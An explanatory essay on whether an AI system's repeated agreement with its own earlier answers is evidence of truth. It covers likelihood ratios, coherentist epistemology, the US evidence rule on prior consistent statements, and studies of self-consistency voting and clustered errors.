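# Is an AI system's consistency with its past statements evidence of truth, or an effect of pressure to stay consistent?

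## What consistency with past statements means, and how it differs from accuracy

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These assistants often give the same answer to the same question on different occasions. Consistency means that a model's statements agree with each other, while accuracy means that they agree with the facts, and a model can have either without the other. Repetition alone therefore doesn't establish that an answer is true, though people may naturally take it as a sign of reliability, as they might with a witness whose account never changes.

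Suppose a museum curator asks an assistant on Monday when the Suez Canal opened. The assistant answers 17 November 1867, two years too early, and saves the date in a note for later use. On Friday the curator asks again in a new conversation, and the assistant gives the same date. With two answers that agree, the curator prints the date on a wall panel.

The assistant may give the same answer twice like this for any of three reasons. Both answers may depend on the real date, through the model's training texts or a source it looked up, and match because the date has not changed. Or the assistant may have repeated Monday's answer on Friday because it was in the note. The curator asked because she did not know the date, so she cannot tell which. A less obvious possibility is that Monday's answer was wrong and that whatever caused the error caused it again on Friday, without any influence from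 the note.

### Two properties and their combinations

Accuracy is the agreement of a statement with the facts, judged by something other than the model's own statements: an archive, a measurement, a software test. Self-consistency is the agreement of a model's statements with one another, whether or not they are true. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put self-consistency into a formula. They take two related questions, x₁ and x₂, let the model produce the answers y₁ and y₂, and score the pair:

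$$\phi(x_1,x_2,y_1,y_2)=\mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1,x_2)\rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\right]-1$$

R is a relation between the questions, for example that they mean the same, and S is the relation that the answers should then have, for example that they mean the same too. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. The score does not depend on whether the answers are true, so a developer can often compute it without an answer key. However, this also allows trivial solutions, and Pres and colleagues warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself simply by being very cautious. They point out that calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, does need an answer key, because the model cannot work out for itself which of its answers were correct.

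Accuracy and self-consistency combine in four ways. For the canal, five answers from five separate conversations might look like this:

| Combination | Five answers to "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" |
|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 1869, 1869, 1869, 1869, 1869 |
| Consistent and wrong | 1867, 1867, 1867, 1867, 1867 |
| Inconsistent and sometimes right | 1869, 1867, 1869, 1869, 1859 |
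| Inconsistent and wrong | 1859, 1867, 1871, 1867, 1865 |

Real systems show the same patterns. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave coding agents (language models that edit software on their own) 50 known bugs to repair, with five independent runs per bug, each on a clean copy of the code. A repair counted as successful if it passed the software's own tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded on all five runs for 27 of the bugs. GPT-5 submitted a repair on every run, and for 19 bugs all five repairs failed. Newer models have since replaced both, so the counts are dated. GPT-5's five failed repairs of one bug resembled one another far more than repairs of unrelated bugs did (a code overlap of 0.36 against 0.05), although no run had access to another. The agent was arriving at the same misreading each time. A wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly without seeing its earlier answers is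 called a self-consistent error.

Mehta also has a category for agents that never succeed but submit a repair on some runs and nothing on others, which is one way to be inconsistent and wrong. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, checks for answers that are right only some of the time. It asks each question ten times and compares the share of all runs that are correct with the share of questions the model gets right in all ten. A model that scores 80% on the first measure and 50% on the second is answering many questions correctly on some runs and wrongly on others.

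### Four kinds of consistency

*BrainBench* has a stricter score, which it calls "consistency", that gives a model nothing for repeating the same wrong answer ten times. Under other studies' definitions, that model would get full marks. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research and found no commonly agreed definition, and some definitions that contradicted each other. Readers therefore learn little from a consistency score unless they know which statements the researchers compared.

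The simplest comparison is between repeated answers to one question in the same words. Psychologists call the equivalent in people test-retest reliability.

Researchers can also test consistency by rewording a question while keeping its meaning. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 had the highest consistency across five prompt styles but the lowest overall accuracy. On 77 of 200 medical exam questions, it chose the same wrong option under all five. An answer that stays the same under rewording doesn't depend on the particular phrasing, but it may still be wrong.

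Consistency can also mean that different claims fit together logically. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation, and a model that accepts that A implies B and that B implies C should accept that A implies C. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites models that endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Logical consistency is a more demanding standard than repetition, but it doesn't guarantee truth. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should therefore reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in the feudal period. The premise is false, because four emperors have followed Meiji, but the model would still pass the consistency check.

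Another kind of consistency, the one in the curator's case, is agreement over time, where today's statement matches what the system said last week. A good result on one kind does not imply a good result on the others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which categorizes consistency tests somewhat differently, notes that models can be highly self-consistent in one category and unstable in another.

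An AI system can be consistent without remembering its past statements. Even when a researcher puts every question in a separate conversation, the system can repeat its answers, answer reworded questions the same way, and give answers that fit together logically. Its answers can also match a record it doesn't have. GPT-5 had no record of its earlier repairs, but its later repairs would have matched one rather well. Memory makes it possible for one statement to cause another.

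Consistency pressure is the causal effect of an earlier statement on a later one, beyond what the earlier statement's value as evidence justifies. If the assistant had read the canal's date in an archive on Monday and could not open the archive on Friday, it would be sensible to rely on the note. Consistency pressure is present when the assistant gives the note more weight than its source justifies. This differs from sycophancy, in which an answer shifts toward what the user says or seems to want, because the influence comes from the model's own earlier statements.

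When a model gives several answers in one response, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four assistants eye charts with 61 letter Es and asked which way each E pointed. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini in its fast mode gave all of them the same label in 96% of trials, yet its accuracy across the charts was 43.0%. Because it gave all 61 labels in one response, it produced the later labels with the earlier ones in its context. The 96% may therefore reflect both repeated misreading and a tendency to continue the earlier labels.

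### How a language model comes to "remember"

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's lesson for users, uses the term "parametric memory" for knowledge stored in the weights. Ordinary conversation does not change the weights. Unless a developer later trains the model on Monday's exchange, its weights on Friday are the same as they were before the curator asked.

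Everything else reaches the model through its context, the text it can read while it produces an answer. This includes its own earlier turns, because the software sends the whole exchange back to the model with each new message. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, each response "becomes part of a future input". The model therefore reads its earlier answers alongside the user's questions and any documents, but often without the reasoning that led to them. In the edition of the guide from the time of Claude 4.6, the software removes the model's reasoning from previous turns and keeps the answers. When a conversation outgrows the available space, some products have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which can leave out details such as caveats.

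Because the context is only text, whoever controls the software can also add statements the model never produced. Researchers do this deliberately with planted answers, which are statements they insert into the context as if the model had written them.

Persistent memory consists of notes that software saves between sessions and later places in the model's context. In an example from Anthropic's lesson, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The curator's wrong date is carried into later conversations the same way. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for developers who build agents, goes further by automatically instructing the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress and thoughts there as it works.

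Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in AI agents, write the general scheme as

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \mathcal{I},o_t,m_t),\qquad m_t=\mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M},o_t)$$

At each step, the software retrieves stored records relevant to the current observation. The model, whose weights stay fixed, then produces an action from its standing instructions, the observation and those records. Nothing in this process separates true records from false ones. Luo and colleagues note that raw records inevitably contain hallucinations (fabricated statements) and logical errors, which is why many designs add a step that reviews and corrects them.

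### Asking again as if for the first time

A model can answer the same question differently each time. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, based on the context so far. In a process called sampling, the software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Novikova and colleagues caution that a high temperature can make a model look more erratic than it is, because it leads to text the model would not normally produce. Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, and Lin lists rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, changes in infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model as causes.

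Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. If the curator repeats her question in an empty context, the model gives a fresh answer, with no access to its earlier ones, and that answer comes from the same p(y | x) as the first. If the first answer y₁ is in the context, the second comes from p(y | x, y₁) instead. The difference between these two distributions is the effect of the record. Suppose the assistant gave 1867 in 30 of 100 fresh conversations and in 90 of 100 conversations that contained the note. The note would then account for 60 percentage points of the agreement, and it would remain to ask how much of that increase the note's value as evidence could justify.

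Researchers can't run this comparison on a single person, because a witness in a second interview remembers the first and can't be returned to her earlier state. They can return a model to its earlier state as often as they like by starting a new conversation with an empty context and unchanged weights. The answers still come from the same weights, so an error in those weights can recur in every new conversation.

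To get fresh answers, Lin advises using separate sessions, so that chat history does not contaminate the repeats, and accessing the model directly through a programming interface, because chat websites may add memory or custom instructions. Researchers must also check that no software between them and the model is returning a stored reply. For ordinary users, opening a new chat is not always enough. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories and files, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The closest ChatGPT users can get to asking a fresh question is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions.

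### Claims and commitments

Some statements are factual claims, and others are promises. An assistant that has said "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" should drop the claim, however often it has repeated it, because the canal opened in 1869. If the assistant tells a curator "I will keep the wall texts under 80 words," it has made a promise, and the curator can fairly complain if a later text runs to 200. Keeping that promise may be a duty, or simply good service, but it is not evidence that 80 words was the right length.

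Roles work similarly. If an assistant plays a character from Lyon for someone practicing French, the character should still come from Lyon next week, even though she is fictional. Luo and colleagues list maintaining a steady persona and steady goals among the reasons developers give agents memory.

Accuracy is harder to define for preferences. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) has language models vote on proposals at different levels of tax, a method borrowed from the branch of economics that asks people what they would pay for things without a market price. The votes can be orderly or disorderly, but they can't be scored for accuracy because there is no true value to compare them with. The closest outside check would be whether a model acts as it voted, which can't be observed here because the model never pays the tax.

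A model's description of its own behavior, such as "I refuse requests of this kind," is a factual claim if a researcher tests it against what the model does. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that changes the description to fit the behavior from training that changes the behavior to fit the description. In the second case, the description works more like a commitment, and it becomes true because the model follows it.

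Memory files mix rules with facts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends project notes such as "Use 2-space indentation" and "API handlers live in src/api/handlers/". The indentation rule holds because the team chose it, while the line about the handlers is true only until someone moves the folder. Claude Code loads both lines into its context in the same way at the start of a session. If the folder has moved, an agent that treats its location as a rule will keep looking for the files in the old place.

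## When agreement between statements raises the probability that they are true

When the curator's assistant gives the same date for the Suez Canal on Monday and on Friday, the match should raise the curator's confidence in that date only if the assistant was more likely to repeat a right date than a wrong one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false, so a ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. For matching answers, the ratio depends on how the assistant produced the second answer, and it is easiest to work out for a yes/no question.

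### Two answers to a yes/no question

Suppose an assistant answers a certain type of yes/no question correctly with probability p = 0.7, whether the truth is yes or no, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A user asks one of these questions twice. Suppose also that the two answers are independent, meaning that to someone who already knew the truth, the first answer would be no help in predicting the second. Both answers are then right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the probability that a matching pair is right is

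$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}\approx 0.845$$

A single answer had a probability of only 0.7. Three matching independent answers would bring it to 0.93, and five to 0.99.

Now let the second answer depend on the first. With probability c the assistant copies its earlier answer from the context, and otherwise it answers afresh with the same accuracy as before. If the first answer was right, the second matches it with probability c + (1−c)p. If the first was wrong, the second matches it with probability c + (1−c)(1−p). The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore

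$$LR=\frac{c+(1-c)p}{c+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

The odds that the first answer is right start at 0.7 to 0.3, and agreement multiplies them by this ratio.

| Probability of copying (c) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability that the matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.753 |
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.700 |

If the assistant copies its first answer four times out of five, the user learns very little by asking a second time, and if it always copies, she learns nothing more however often she asks.

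Disagreement between answers is informative even when the assistant usually copies its earlier answer. A copied answer always matches the original, so a mismatch can only come from a fresh answer, and its likelihood ratio is (1−p)/p = 0.43 for any copying probability c below 1. A changed answer should therefore lower the user's confidence in the original answer from 0.7 to 0.5.

All of this assumes that the assistant copies right and wrong answers equally often. Agreement is stronger evidence than the table shows if the assistant copies right answers more often, but it is weaker evidence, and can even be evidence against the answer, if the assistant copies wrong ones more often.

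### Shared errors without copying

Independence can also fail when the assistant has no access to its earlier answer. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 70% of questions, and right only 5% of the time on the other 30%, where its training has left it with a misconception. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If a user collects two fresh answers to a question, then

$$P(\text{both right})=0.7(0.95)^2+0.3(0.05)^2=0.6325$$

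$$P(\text{both wrong})=0.7(0.05)^2+0.3(0.95)^2=0.2725$$

The probability that a matching pair is right is 0.6325/0.905, or about 0.70. Agreement has raised it by two percentage points from 0.68, the accuracy of a single answer. Treating the answers as independent would have given 0.82.

As the number of matching answers grows, the probability that they are right levels off at 0.70, because the user has learned only that the model gives a stable answer to this question, and 30% of such answers are wrong. Mehta's coding agent, which made similar failed repairs to the same bug, shows that such errors occur in practice, but how common they are has to be measured.

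For the model with misconceptions, the likelihood ratio of agreement is 1.09, the same as for the assistant that copies its earlier answer 80% of the time. The first would agree with itself in roughly 91% of pairs and the second in 92%. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which assistant she is using, but she could find out by hiding the earlier answer from it. The copying assistant would then agree with itself in only 58% of pairs, and those pairs would be right 84.5% of the time. Nothing would change for the model with misconceptions, because it never saw its earlier answer. Its answers need to be checked against a source whose errors have a different cause, such as an archive.

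### Lewis and BonJour on agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have long disputed whether agreement can support a claim when no single statement gives much reason to believe it. The dispute is part of the debate over coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by fitting together with other beliefs. Critics object that beliefs can fit together perfectly without any connection to the world, and that for any coherent set there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The fullest current survey is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Olsson (2025), who wrote it, has taken a side in the debate, having proved some of the main results against coherentism.

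C. I. Lewis gave the argument its best-known form in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story." Each report alone supports the story only slightly. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. When the witnesses agree, the most likely explanation is that they are telling the truth.

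Agreement between independent witnesses can greatly raise the probability that what they say is true. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche, 2010) describes a crime with ten suspects, each with a 0.1 probability of guilt before anyone testifies. Suppose each witness names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks at random among the nine innocent people. If one witness names Smith, he is still probably innocent. If two independent witnesses name him, the probability of his guilt rises to 0.62, and with three it rises to 0.86.

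Lewis's argument requires the false stories to be "equally possible choices." This is the premise a language model is most likely to violate. If its training texts contain one popular wrong date for the canal, its wrong answers will cluster on that date, and two of them will often match.

Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), agreed with Lewis that the witnesses must be independent, but thought that independence was enough. Lewis held that each report also needs some credibility of its own, however small. He applied this to memory too, arguing that agreement can't make recollections credible if individually they have no credibility at all.

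The disagreement is about whether three conditions can all hold at once. Let A be the claim, and E₁ and E₂ the two reports that A is true.

- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).
- No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- Support from agreement: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

BonJour's position requires all three. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that they conflict, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The core of the proof is that the likelihood ratios of conditionally independent reports multiply. A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged has a ratio of 1, and 1 × 1 = 1, so combining such reports also leaves the probability unchanged. In the case of the ten suspects, witnesses who guess at random name the culprit one time in ten. Even if twenty of them named Smith, the probability that he is the culprit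 would still be 0.1. But if each report has some credibility, two independent reports always support the claim more than one does.

Coherentists have replied by questioning the conditions. Huemer came to think his own objection was mistaken, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) he redefined independence as P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A). He also weakened the condition on credibility, so that a report counts as worthless by itself if it has no effect when the other witness fails to back it up. Under these new conditions, agreement can be evidence of truth. But his definition of independence is too broad to settle the question about AI systems. The assistant that copies 80% of the time satisfies it, because its second answer matches a right first answer with probability 0.94 and a wrong one with probability 0.86.

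Roche suggests that BonJour instead meant that a report without credibility is one that leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5. With ten suspects, such a report has already raised the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second would raise it to 0.9. On this reading, agreement does add support, but only because each witness was informative on their own. Ted Poston goes further and argues that the result against BonJour comes from the probabilistic framework, and that theories which define coherence through explanation can avoid it.

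Lewis's position is the stronger one for repeated answers, where the probabilistic framework fits well. An AI system's answers need a record of accuracy, checked against something outside the system, before their agreement can be strong evidence that they are true. A user who doesn't know whether the system is reliable on a topic can't find out by asking it again.

### Whether a more coherent account is more likely to be true

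Repeated answers all make the same claim, while the parts of a longer account make different claims that may fit together more or less well. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a separate objection about such accounts in *What Price Coherence?* (1994), arguing that making an account more coherent can make it less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a simpler example than theirs. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims together are more coherent than the first two, but they must be less probable, because they can't all be true unless the first two are.

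Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this compares the wrong probabilities. Anyone judging the account also knows that Jane, Carl and Rick made their reports, and Rick's report is evidence. Given his report, the larger set can be more probable than the smaller one was before he spoke. The answer relies on Rick being a separate source. If Jane had made up the penguin to rescue her story, the account would fit together just as well, but her addition would be no evidence for it. An assistant may be doing the same when it supplies an explanation after a user points out a conflict between two of its claims.

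Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) later went further, each proving that there is no coherence measure on which a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal, even if the reports are independent and individually credible. Philosophers had hoped to find such a measure. A coherence measure is a formula that assigns a degree of coherence to a set of claims using only their probabilities. For example, the overlap measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their individual probabilities.

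Bovens and Hartmann compared sets of claims that had the same prior probability and were reported by equally reliable witnesses. They found two sets of three claims for which the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more likely to be true, given the reports. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

Olsson considered two witnesses who make the same report, fixing the initial probability that a witness is reliable but letting the prior probability of the report vary. In this setup, more coherent reports can be less likely to be true, as a calculation with Shogenji's measure shows. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the culprit and otherwise names a suspect at random, weighted by how likely each is to be guilty. If both name Smith, and he was one of ten equally likely suspects, the coherence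 is 10 and the probability that he did it is 0.93. If he was already the prime suspect, with a 0.9 probability of guilt, the coherence is only 1.1, but the probability that he did it rises to 0.98. The overlap measure avoids this result only by giving every case of full agreement the same score.

Some philosophers reply that Olsson's comparison is unfair, because a claim that starts at 0.9 has an obvious advantage. They want to hold more things equal, but according to the encyclopedia, if they hold enough equal, coherence will track truth by definition. Others accept the proofs and look for a weaker connection. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is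 probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is lacking.

The proofs rule out a general ranking of accounts by coherence. The calculation for the ten suspects still holds, so agreement between independent and individually credible witnesses makes a claim more probable. But Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson all assume that the witnesses are independent. Two answers from the same language model's weights may not be, especially if they are given in the same context.

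### When it is reasonable to rely on an earlier answer

An answer that a model copies from its past statements can still be very likely to be true, even though the copy isn't additional evidence. The model therefore doesn't have to ignore its record and answer every question afresh.

Take the case in which the assistant saved a note from an archive on Monday and can't open the archive on Friday, and suppose the curator asks whether the canal opened before 1870. The archive gives the right answer 98% of the time, and a fresh answer would be right 70% of the time. If the fresh answer conflicts with the note, and their errors are independent, the odds in favor of the note are

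$$\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.7/0.3}=21$$

or a probability of about 0.95. The assistant should follow the note every time. Friday's answer then tells the curator nothing that Monday's didn't, but it is right 98% of the time, and a policy of answering afresh would have brought that down to 70%.

The same applies if the earlier answer came from longer reasoning than the model can now repeat, or from a software test whose output has since disappeared. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence allows for this with a principle that gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own. A note deserves similar treatment if it records a test result rather than a guess.

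If Monday's answer was only a guess by the same model with the same information, and it conflicts with Friday's fresh answer, the two are equally likely to be right, even though Monday's came first. If the assistant has a document open on Friday that makes its fresh answer right 90% of the time, it should prefer the fresh answer, because the probability that Monday's guess is right is then only about 0.21.

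In practice, a model often lacks the information to distinguish these situations. The reasoning behind its earlier answers may be gone, and a saved note may give a date without its source. Suppose half of an assistant's notes come from the archive and half from guesses that are right 70% of the time. An unlabeled note is then right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a fresh answer. Following the notes is therefore the best policy available, even though it will sometimes preserve a wrong guess.

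A model can repeat a wrong note without giving it too much weight. To show consistency pressure, a researcher has to know how reliable the earlier answer was and what the model could tell about its source. Developers can reduce the problem by having the assistant save the source with the claim.

### The American rule on prior consistent statements

Courts face a similar problem when a witness's testimony matches an earlier statement. In *Di Carlo v. United States* (1925), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why a neutral witness's early identification of a person can support a later one in court. Fresh recollection, it wrote, can be "a valid check upon the contrivance of that pseudo memory." Like the note from the archive, the early statement deserves weight because the witness made it under better conditions.

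Other earlier statements are weaker evidence. The common law generally distrusted them because witnesses can easily manufacture them before a trial, according to the legal treatise section *§ 32.03 Prior Consistent Statements*. Today, under Rule 801(d)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party in a US federal court may use a matching earlier statement as proof of what it asserts only if the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it. The party must also offer the statement either to rebut a charge that the witness recently fabricated the testimony or acted from a recent improper influence or motive, or to restore the witness's credibility after an attack on another ground.

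An amendment added the second purpose in 2014. In *The Dangers of Misinterpreting Recently Amended FRE 801(d)(1)(B)*, Kirkpatrick and Mueller (2016) warn judges against concluding that every consistent statement offered to rehabilitate a witness now counts as proof. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered the latest revision of the rule in April, and it is due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The revision leaves the wording on consistent statements unchanged but makes it easier to use a witness's inconsistent statements as proof. According to the committee note the Court sent to Congress with the revision, both types of statement will count as proof whenever they are admissible on the witness's credibility.

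The leading case on timing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tome v. United States* (1995). Prosecutors had charged a father with sexually abusing his young daughter, and the defense argued that the accusation was invented so that the girl could stay with her mother. The prosecution called six witnesses, who recounted seven statements she had made outside court, all after the alleged motive arose. By five votes to four, the Court held that a consistent statement can rebut such a charge only if the witness made it before the motive existed. It therefore reversed the appeals court's decision to uphold the conviction. The Court accepted that later statements might have some value, but found that they rebut the charge "in a less direct and forceful way." The ruling concerned what the jury could hear, and did not decide whether the accusation was true.

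A likelihood ratio shows why the timing matters. Suppose a guard accuses a colleague of theft, and the defense says the guard invented the story because he resented the colleague's promotion in June. If the story is true, there might be a 50% chance that the guard told his wife about it in April. If resentment over the promotion is the only source of the story, the chance might be 1%. A statement from April is then 50 times more probable if the story is true. A statement from July is weaker evidence, because a resentful guard could have told his wife the invented story by then. If the chance of that is 40%, compared with 50% if the story is true, the ratio is only 1.25.

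For an AI system, the earlier answer in the context corresponds to the promotion. A matching answer is like the guard's April statement if the model gave it without the note in its context, and like the July statement if the note was there.

The April statement is strong evidence against the charge that the guard made up the story out of resentment, but he may have mistaken someone else for his colleague in April and repeated the mistake ever since. The Court made the same distinction in *Tome*, where it asked whether the girl's statements rebutted the alleged motive and treated the truth of her testimony as a separate question. Similarly, a fresh answer that matches the note can show that the note didn't produce it, and still be wrong for the same reason as the note.

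## Answers given without memory: how well consistency predicts accuracy

When an AI system gives the same answer several times without memory of its earlier answers, it may be right each time or repeating the same error. Researchers can measure how often each happens by asking questions with known answers. Several widely used methods assume that the answers agree mostly because they are correct.

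### Voting, hallucination checks and semantic entropy

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning in 2022, under the name "self-consistency". The software puts the same question to a model many times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. Each time, the model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. The software ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers y₁ to y_N and returns the most common one:

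$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% when the most common answer from 40 chains was used.

Voting can succeed even on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer in 30% of samples and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. The right answer is then three times as common as any other and will usually win. But if one wrong answer appears in 45% of the samples, it will usually win, and more samples make this more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that accuracy always improves with more samples, but that is true only in the first case.

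In 2023, Potsawee Manakul and colleagues used the same idea to detect fabricated statements. Their tool, SelfCheckGPT, samples more responses from the model and checks them for disagreement. It assumes that facts the model has learned will recur across the samples, while invented details will vary.

A difficulty for such tools is that two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by sorting the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the score is

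$$SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the score is 0. If eight give 1869 and two give 1867, the score is about 0.50, and it rises as the answers vary more. A high score is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The warning works well for wrong answers that vary between samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the wrong answers that varied.

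Agreement is also useful for deciding when to trust an AI agent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), three of four models gained 6 to 14 percentage points in accuracy when they answered only if three separate runs agreed, but they then answered only 54–62% of the tasks. A majority vote over the three runs, which answers every task, gained at most 2 points, so for these agents, comparing runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for finding a better one.

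### How much agreement is worth in recent models

In the largest recent audit, how well agreement among repeated answers predicted accuracy depended on the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science exam, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and exam, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was always positive but ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

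Ding's figures for GPQA are also enough to calculate the likelihood ratio from the previous section. This ratio is the odds that a majority answer is right when at least 80% of the samples agree on it, divided by the odds that a majority answer is right across all questions.

| Model | Majority right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority right on those | Likelihood ratio |
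|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second set of runs | 52% | 59% | 61% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% | 1.9 |

The first two rows cover the same questions, as do the last two. GPT-4.1, the larger model, gave the most consistent answers, but that consistency was the weakest evidence of accuracy. When at least 40 of its 50 answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

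Nobody recorded which model versions the course used, and the participants wrote their own prompts. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using known versions from April 2025 and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy. These models are several generations old, but an exploratory check on newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence in the strongest one.

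Voting among a model's answers is least reliable on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), small models were less accurate with a vote over 64 samples than with a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. The second question above would lead us to expect this, because a vote removes occasional right answers as well as occasional wrong ones. The average score can still rise because many of these losses are small. A model that was right in 5% of samples can lose only 5 percentage points. The study tried to identify which problems to leave out of the vote, using two measures that take little computation. Both agreement among the first few samples and the model's uncertainty about each next piece of text failed.

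### Reasoning and the clustering of errors

Most current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and it isn't clear whether this makes agreement among their answers more or less informative. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Both modes use the same weights, which avoids the training differences between separate reasoning models and ordinary ones. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times.

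Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers, of which n_a are the particular answer a, then the collision rate is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With six wrong answers, four of them identical and the other two different, the rate is 12/30, or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Nine of the comparisons could be restricted to problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode, and reasoning still raised the rate in all nine.

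These rates contradict a premise of C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses, that all false stories are equally likely to be chosen. If wrong answers were equally likely, two of them would match a third of the time on GPQA, where each question has three wrong options, and almost never on mathematics problems with no fixed list of options. Wrong answers match far more often than that, both with and without reasoning.

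Some of the agreement on multiple-choice exams comes from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. A fixed preference can't explain the effect of reasoning, though, because the weights and prompts were the same in both modes.

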